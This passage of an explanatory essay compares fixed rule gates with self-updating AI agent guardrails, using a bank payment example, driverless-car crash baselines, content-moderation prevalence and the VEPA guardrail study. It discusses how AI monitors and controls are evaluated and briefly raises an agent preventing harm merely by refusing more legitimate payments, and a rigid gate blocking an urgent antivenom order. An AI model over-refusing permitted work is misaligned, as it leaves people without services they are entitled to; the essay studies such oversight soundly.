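Some refusals also have irreversible effects. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent tries to order antivenom at night, and the gate blocks any order above $5,000 without a manager's approval. The price has doubled since staff set the limit and now exceeds it, no manager is awake, and the patient cannot wait until morning. Refusing the order has become the dangerous option because the price changed and the limit did not.

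Permanence therefore makes sense for only a few rules. A rule that the agent must stop when an authorised person tells it to is a strong candidate, because changes in the world will seldom make it wrong and a weaker version could be disastrous. Dollar limits and definitions of a familiar account are poor candidates.

### Recording what nobody changed

The bank can measure drift by running the same rules on events from different years. Staff take the 1,000 attempted thefts from the old rule's first year and the 1,000 from this year, and count how many of each today's rules would stop. If the rules would stop 900 from the first year and 300 from this year, the rules cannot explain the difference, because both tests use the same ones.

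The replay must also include thefts that the gate prevented. Every theft that customers report this year got past the current rules, so replaying those rules on the reported cases alone would always give a score of zero. The bank needs to estimate the prevented thefts by releasing some refused payments at random or using phone calls about them.

Appeals can reveal some outdated refusals and help the people affected. If 500 customers appeal and the bank finds that 450 of them were honest, it knows of at least 450 wrongful refusals. The true number in this example is 39,700, but most people whose payment fails try another way or give up instead of appealing. The bank should not treat a fall in appeals as good news until it has checked that customers still know how to appeal.

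It is also useful to count the events that no rule covers. AWS's gate blocks any action that no rule permits, so a log can separate these refusals from those caused by an explicit prohibition. If refusals for lack of a rule rise from 20 to 400 a week after the agent gets a new tool, somebody probably needs to write rules for that tool. Staff would count approvals that matched no rule if the gate allows whatever no rule forbids. Neither count would reveal the $50 trick, because a rule covers familiar accounts but produces the wrong decision.

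Once staff know about a problem, they can enter it in a dated register of changes that nobody has made yet. An entry for the $50 trick might contain:

- the date staff first knew about it, May 3
- the proposed change, which is to treat an account as familiar only 60 days after the first payment
- the estimated harm, about two thefts or $4,000 a day
- the decision to postpone the change, with the reason and the name of the person who decided
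- the date of the next review

If the entry is still open after 90 days, customers have lost about $360,000 since staff learned of the trick. The manager may have had a good reason to wait, such as a risk that the new rule would block thousands of legitimate payments, but now has to compare that risk with a loss figure that grows every day. The register won't include dangers that nobody knows about, and staff may leave entries out if managers use it to assign blame.

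Since 2017, the FDA has published a register of this kind, listing drugs that are no longer under patent but have no approved generic version. Mulligan reports that the FDA approved an average of 54 generic applications a month in the two years before May 2017 and 73 a month in the next two. The list cannot explain all of the increase, because the agency also got a new head who wanted more competition, and Congress told it to give priority to drugs with few competitors. But manufacturers could use the list to find drugs that still had no generic version, which they could not do with a count of approvals.

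## Outcome baselines and fair comparisons of the two designs

The bank's figures of 17.5 harmful transfers per million payments under the gate and 2.5 under the memory agent are invented. To replace them with real ones, the bank needs an outcome baseline, which is the rate of harm under a stated alternative. The gate's rate of 17.5 is bad compared with 2.5 under the memory agent, but it would be good if the clerks who used to pay the invoices had allowed 60.

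A usable baseline needs four things:

- A definition of harm that applies to both designs. If harm means breaking one of the gate's rules, an agent without rules can never do any.
- A count of exposure, such as the number of payments customers requested.
- Equal detection. If staff investigate every payment the gate allows but wait for complaints about the agent, the gate will look worse than it is.
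- A similar mix of tasks, because some payments are much riskier than others.

### Incidents without a denominator

Public records of AI harm rarely include exposure. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection drawn mostly from news reports, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that such a count mixes three quantities:

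reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

If reports of harm double while use triples, and the share of harms that get reported stays the same, harm per use has fallen by a third. Someone who sees only the number of reports will think the technology is getting more dangerous.

Abraham and colleagues checked the database against a better source, California's state records. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The database recorded at most 4 driverless-car incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.199. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents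 per million miles seemed to decline. That decline was not statistically significant, so the data do not establish that the cars became safer, but a flat count is compatible with a falling rate.

Most AI systems have no equivalent of mileage. For deepfakes, the researchers had to estimate exposure from the number of "stars" eight popular programs had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars do not show how often anyone used the programs. To compare gates with adaptive agents, someone would need to know which design was responsible for each incident and how many actions each design had taken in total.

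Compulsory reporting does not necessarily solve this. The serious-incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires do not cover actions that went well. American rules on driverless cars have the same gap. Companies have to report their crashes to the federal government but not their miles, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates. A company with a poor rate also has less reason to publish it. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common yardstick for comparing safety claims.

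### Easy work looks safe

Even accurate rates can mislead if the two designs do different work. People can write good rules for stable, well-understood tasks, so companies may use fixed gates for those tasks and adaptive agents for work that changes too fast for written rules. The fixed gates would then look safer because their tasks are easier.

Suppose the bank uses its gate mainly for payments to regular suppliers and its memory agent mainly for payments to new ones:

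| | Gate: payments | Gate: thefts per million | Agent: payments | Agent: thefts per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular suppliers | 11 million | 3 | 2 million | 2 |
| New suppliers | 1 million | 30 | 10 million | 20 |
| All payments | 12 million | 5.25 | 12 million | 17 |

The agent allows a third fewer thefts than the gate on each kind of payment, but its overall theft rate is more than three times as high. The bank can compare the designs fairly by applying each one's rates to the same mix of payments. If half the payments went to new suppliers, the gate would allow 16.5 thefts per million and the agent 11.

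This correction works only if the bank knows what makes a payment risky and both designs have handled every kind of payment. If the fixed-gate system had never handled a payment to a new supplier, the bank could not calculate how well it would have handled one. The comparison can also be biased against gates. A cautious company might use gates for its most dangerous work and adaptive agents for low-risk work such as sorting office mail, which would make gates look worse than they are.

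### How many actions a comparison takes

Serious harms are rare, so it takes a lot of actions to compare them. Let r₁ and r₂ be the serious harms per million actions under the two designs. The number of actions the bank needs from each design, in millions, is approximately:

n = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the bank an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). To distinguish 1 serious harm per million actions from 2, the bank needs about 24 million actions for each design, since n = 7.84 × (1 + 2) / (2 − 1)² = 23.5 million.

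| Harms per million, worse design | Harms per million, better design | Actions needed for each design | Time at a million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 million | 3 weeks |
| 2 | 1 | 24 million | 2 years |
| 1.5 | 1 | 78 million | 6.5 years |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.4 billion | 196 years |

The formula assumes that harms are independent, but thefts cluster. If every thief who finds a gap robs ten customers before somebody closes it, the bank needs ten times as many actions, and the comparison takes nearly 20 years instead of two.

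The three-week figure in the first row is far too optimistic because all 210 thefts under the gate came from the same missing rule. For this estimate, they are closer to one event than to 210, since another year might have had no such gaps, or three.

Both designs would also change during a two-year comparison. At the current pace, the gate would receive about 80 updates, the agent would make 40,000 memory writes, and the bank would probably replace the underlying language model at least once. The comparison would therefore measure how well each design handled change, which is the question in dispute, but not how well the version in use on the last day performs.

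### How driverless cars got a baseline

Driverless cars are probably the best example of an AI system with an outcome baseline. For years, though, people compared them by counting disengagements, the times when a human safety driver took control or the software handed it back. California made companies report these, and the press ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

The disengagement rate is weak evidence about crashes. A careful company that tells its drivers to take over early gets a worse score, and any company can improve its score by testing on empty roads. Converting disengagements into crashes requires an assumption about how many would have ended in a crash. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses an industry estimate of 2% to 8%, which converts one disengagement per 60,000 miles into one crash per 750,000 to 3 million miles. That fourfold range comes entirely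 from the assumed percentage. A car with no safety driver has no such takeovers to count.

Waymo (2023) proposed a better comparison when its cars had driven a million miles without a human driver. It suggested counting only crashes that human drivers would typically report (Waymo had two) and adjusting for differences in roads, traffic, weather and time of day.

*Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), shows how much work a fair comparison takes. During the study period, 2021 to 2024, operators of self-driving cars had to report even trivial contact to the federal government. The data on human drivers come from police reports, and more than half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents that were not really crashes, happened off public roads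 or occurred while a human was driving, which left 736. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of these to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 of them, or 22%.

This last step reverses the result. Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel had 372 of the 736 crashes, in about 50 million miles. Only 64 of the 372 were serious enough to count, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same areas, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 60% to 75%). Counting all 372 crashes would give Waymo a rate of 7.4 per million miles and make its cars seem to crash almost twice as often as people.

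The judgement is subjective, but the data partly support it. The federal records mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not worth reporting, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of those clearly worth reporting. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if about 203 of its crashes were worth reporting, more than three times as many as the researchers found.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes these comparisons with human drivers:

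| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The injury benchmark includes a correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The correction is reasonable, but it raises the estimated benefit. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, which it calculated by subtracting its actual injury crashes from those the benchmark predicts. Without the correction, the human injury crash rate would be about 2.6, the reduction about 74% and the number of people about 510.

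Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark depends heavily on location, with human drivers having 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo's San Francisco cars were compared with Phoenix drivers, their 90% reduction would fall to 66%.

### Objections to the driving figures

Deaths are still too rare to compare. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so Waymo's having none over that distance is weak evidence. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied driverless car safety, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo needs a billion miles before anyone can know its effect on deaths.

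Koopman also objects that most of the miles come from places with good driving conditions, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Teoh and colleagues excluded motorways from both the Waymo and human data but had no mileage data by speed limit, so they could not correct for this difference. These objections are good reasons not to apply the result to snowstorms or country roads, but they are much weaker grounds for dismissing a difference of 68% in the same cities.

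People also disagree about which human drivers to use as the baseline. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. The age of the car seems to matter little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites insurance data from 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers of the latest cars.

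Professional drivers may be a tougher comparison. A New York report concluded that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire fleet but a much higher rate of crashes involving serious injury or death. Miller (2026), a transport newsletter writer, rejects that conclusion. Waymo's published figures imply only about three such crashes in 271 million miles, so one or two more would considerably change any comparison.

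Empty cars complicate the injury figures because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has no occupants to injure. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. The share of crashes that injure someone is lower for driverless cars than for human drivers, and Jang (2026) calculates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That part of the gap is a benefit to a city counting injured residents, but not to a passenger choosing a taxi.

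Jang also found that the same event can mean different things for human-driven and driverless cars. A tow after a human crash usually means serious damage, but robotaxi companies tow any car that cannot resume driving by itself. Only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, reversing crashes look ten times as common among serious driverless crashes as among serious human ones. No reversing crashes remain among the serious driverless crashes if only tows of the other vehicle count. The bank could make the same mistake by counting every payment sent to a manager as a near miss, since the gate routinely sends payments to managers.

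Jang had a language model classify the crashes from the companies' written accounts. In 26 cases, the record of where the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car had hit the other one, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Its classifications tended to follow the companies' framing. A bank could similarly undercount harmful payments if it has a language model look for them in the agent's own notes.

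### From removals to prevalence

Social media companies once reported mainly how many posts they removed. That number rises if users post more hate speech, the filters catch a larger share of it, or the company bans more kinds of speech, so it is hard to tell whether a higher number is an improvement.

Facebook began publishing a better measure, prevalence, in 2018, and YouTube followed in 2021. Prevalence is the share of all views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. Reviewers estimate it by judging the content seen in a random sample of views. YouTube's first published figure, for the last quarter of 2020, was 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views. Prevalence includes what the filters missed, and it gives more weight to content with more views.

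The number of payments the gate blocks is the bank's equivalent of removals. To estimate prevalence, investigators would check a random sample of the payments each design allowed, without knowing which design had allowed them. Thefts are much rarer than bad videos, so they would have to sample risky payments at a higher rate and then weight the results to correct for this, as with the random release of blocked payments.

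Each platform's reviewers judge content against the company's own rules, so the measured prevalence of violations falls if the company permits more. The bank should count stolen money instead of broken rules, so that relaxing a rule cannot improve its figure.

### VEPA against two rival guardrails

Researchers have compared guardrails on identical streams of events. The fullest example is *VEPA*, which Duy Nguyen and colleagues, most of them at Google, published in October 2026. Their guardrail uses formal rules like those of a fixed gate, but an AI writes them:

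1. A language model turns each proposed action into a form with fixed fields, such as the recipient, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone authorised the action.
2. The rules allow or refuse the action. If no rule applies, the guardrail abstains.
3. After each round, the system learns the right answer for half the events. A stronger model then proposes up to 30 revisions, trying to fix the mistakes without spoiling decisions that were already right.
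4. A deterministic verifier rejects any revision that contains an invalid rule or a conflict, which means that two rules could give opposite answers to the same event.
5. An accepted rule takes force only when it has enough evidence. It needs at least 13 supporting cases if none contradicts it, and about 32 if one does.

The researchers define regression precisely. Let C be a set of events e with known right answers y, all of which the old rules decided correctly. If G(e) is the decision on event e, the regressions are:

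Reg = {(e, y) in C : G_old(e) = y and G_new(e) ≠ y}

If the old rules correctly allowed a rent payment, but after a rule against fake invoices is added the new rules refuse it or abstain, that payment is a regression. The bank could use this definition for its own gate. Unlike the change failure rate, it does not depend on anyone complaining or reversing the update, but staff need to know the right answers.

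The two main competing systems also adapt by themselves. AGrail keeps a list of safety checks in ordinary language and revises it after feedback. LiSA, a guardrail by Kim and colleagues that learns from complaints, keeps general lessons and adds narrower ones where similar cases have different right answers. In both systems, a language model interprets the text, so the same check or lesson can lead to different decisions.

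The test used about 3,300 recorded cases from three benchmarks of agent safety and security. Every guardrail received the same cases in the same order and decided each one before learning the answer. By the last round, VEPA's active rules covered about 80%, 88% and 89% of events in the three benchmarks. The table shows the results for the three benchmarks mixed together. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 here and averages the scores for allowing and refusing.

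| Guardrail | Final F1 | Previously correct decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 7.5% |

These F1 scores include only events that VEPA's active rules covered. The rivals had to decide the same events, but this selection probably favours VEPA, because a rule becomes active only after doing well on similar cases. The researchers also ran a fairer comparison in which a language model decided the events that no rule covered, and VEPA still came first.

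Removing the verifier lowered VEPA's F1 by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by only 0.03. This experiment covered the whole stream and counted every abstention as a mistake, so the 0.13 drop is not comparable with VEPA's 0.06 lead over LiSA. The result still suggests that mechanical checking matters a lot when an AI writes the rules.

The evidence requirement is weaker than it sounds. A rule qualifies when the median estimate of its error rate is at most 5%, which leaves up to a 50% chance that the true rate is above 5%. The cases that inspired a rule also count as evidence for it, which the researchers acknowledge introduces bias.

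Rankings like these depend heavily on the test. In Kim and colleagues' own experiments, LiSA had an F1 of 0.962, compared with 0.857 for AGrail. In the VEPA tests, LiSA led by only 0.02, and AGrail scored slightly higher (0.77 to 0.76) when 10% of the feedback was wrong. The two papers share four authors, so bias against LiSA probably doesn't explain the difference. They used different benchmarks and feedback, and LiSA may do best where similar cases often have different right answers. In Kim and colleagues' tests, removing LiSA's narrower lessons lowered its F1 from 0.962 to 0.931.

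The VEPA study did not include a gate updated by people, which is its main limit for the dispute over fixed gates. The researchers explain that most formal guardrails need a written policy or other information that their test did not supply. The study therefore shows that one way of updating rules automatically did better than others, but not whether it would do better than the bank's staff.

The right answers are also benchmark labels, so they don't measure harm to anyone. The F1 score gives refusing and allowing equal weight, though a theft costs the bank's customers $2,000 and a delayed payment $20. And recorded cases can't show how thieves would react to a new rule.

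### A fair trial

The bank could keep the same stream and test its gate, with staff updating the rules, against the memory agent. Both would use the same language model, tools and budget for staff time. Otherwise, one might do better only because it had a better model or more investigators.

The gate has written rules and people who change them, while the memory agent has neither. Comparing them with a third system like VEPA, which has written rules that an AI updates, would help separate the effects of the rules and the people. If that system did as well as the staffed gate, the benefit would seem to come from the rules rather than the people.

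The comparison begins with three months of shadow running, in which the bank's existing system makes the payments and the competing designs only record what they would have done. If two designs disagree on 2 in every 1,000 payments, and the bank makes a million payments a month, they disagree 2,000 times a month. Investigators phone the suppliers behind a random 500 of these without knowing which design made which decision. They also check some payments on which the designs agreed, because both may be wrong. Shadow running puts no customer at extra risk, but thieves will adapt to the existing system rather than to the designs being tested.

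**Planted hazards.** An outside team invents 20 new kinds of fraud and starts each on a secret date, with the money going to accounts the bank controls. Because the team knows the date, the bank can measure the whole exposure window, which it can rarely do for real fraud. Planted invoices also need far smaller samples. If the designs catch shares p₁ and p₂ of them, the number needed for each design is:

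n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The team needs 196 planted invoices per design to distinguish a 90% catch rate from an 80% one, instead of 24 million payments. Invoices of the same kind tend to succeed or fail together, so planting ten each of 20 kinds is better than planting 200 of one. The team should also plant unusual but honest payments, because otherwise a design that refuses everything will score best. Planted fraud shows how well each design responds to a danger, but not how often that kind of danger occurs in practice.

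The designs then make real payments. The bank should randomly assign whole business customers to each design, after grouping them by size and by how often they pay new suppliers, so that neither design gets the easy work. If the bank assigned each payment separately, a thief who failed under one design could send the invoice again and reach the other. Staff who update the gate must not see what the memory agent has learned, because the agent's discoveries would then improve the gate's results. Thieves may still move to customers with the weaker design, which would exaggerate the difference between the two.

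To include harm from omission, the bank counts every theft a design allowed, whether it followed a bad change or no change at all. It also counts legitimate payments that a design refused, delayed or never made. The bank releases a small random share of refused payments under both designs to find wrongful refusals.

The bank should run a frozen first-day copy of each design alongside the live version throughout, without acting on the copies' decisions. Suppose the gate stops 950 of 1,000 attempted thefts and its frozen copy would have stopped 900, while the memory agent stops 930 and its frozen copy would have stopped 600. The gate protects customers slightly better, but adaptation prevented 330 more thefts for the agent and only 50 more for the gate. The bank should make the same comparison for wrongful refusals, since an agent could prevent more thefts merely by refusing more requests.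 Without the frozen copies, a defender of the gate could credit safe adaptation for results that came from good original rules.

Before the trial starts, the bank should publish how it will add up the harms and what difference would count as a win. It should also set a loss at which it will stop either design early. The trial has to last long enough for several real frauds to appear, because a year without any would test only the rules and notes that each design started with. Even a clear result would come from one team of rule writers and one team of agent builders, so other companies would have to repeat the trial before anyone could attribute the difference to the designs.
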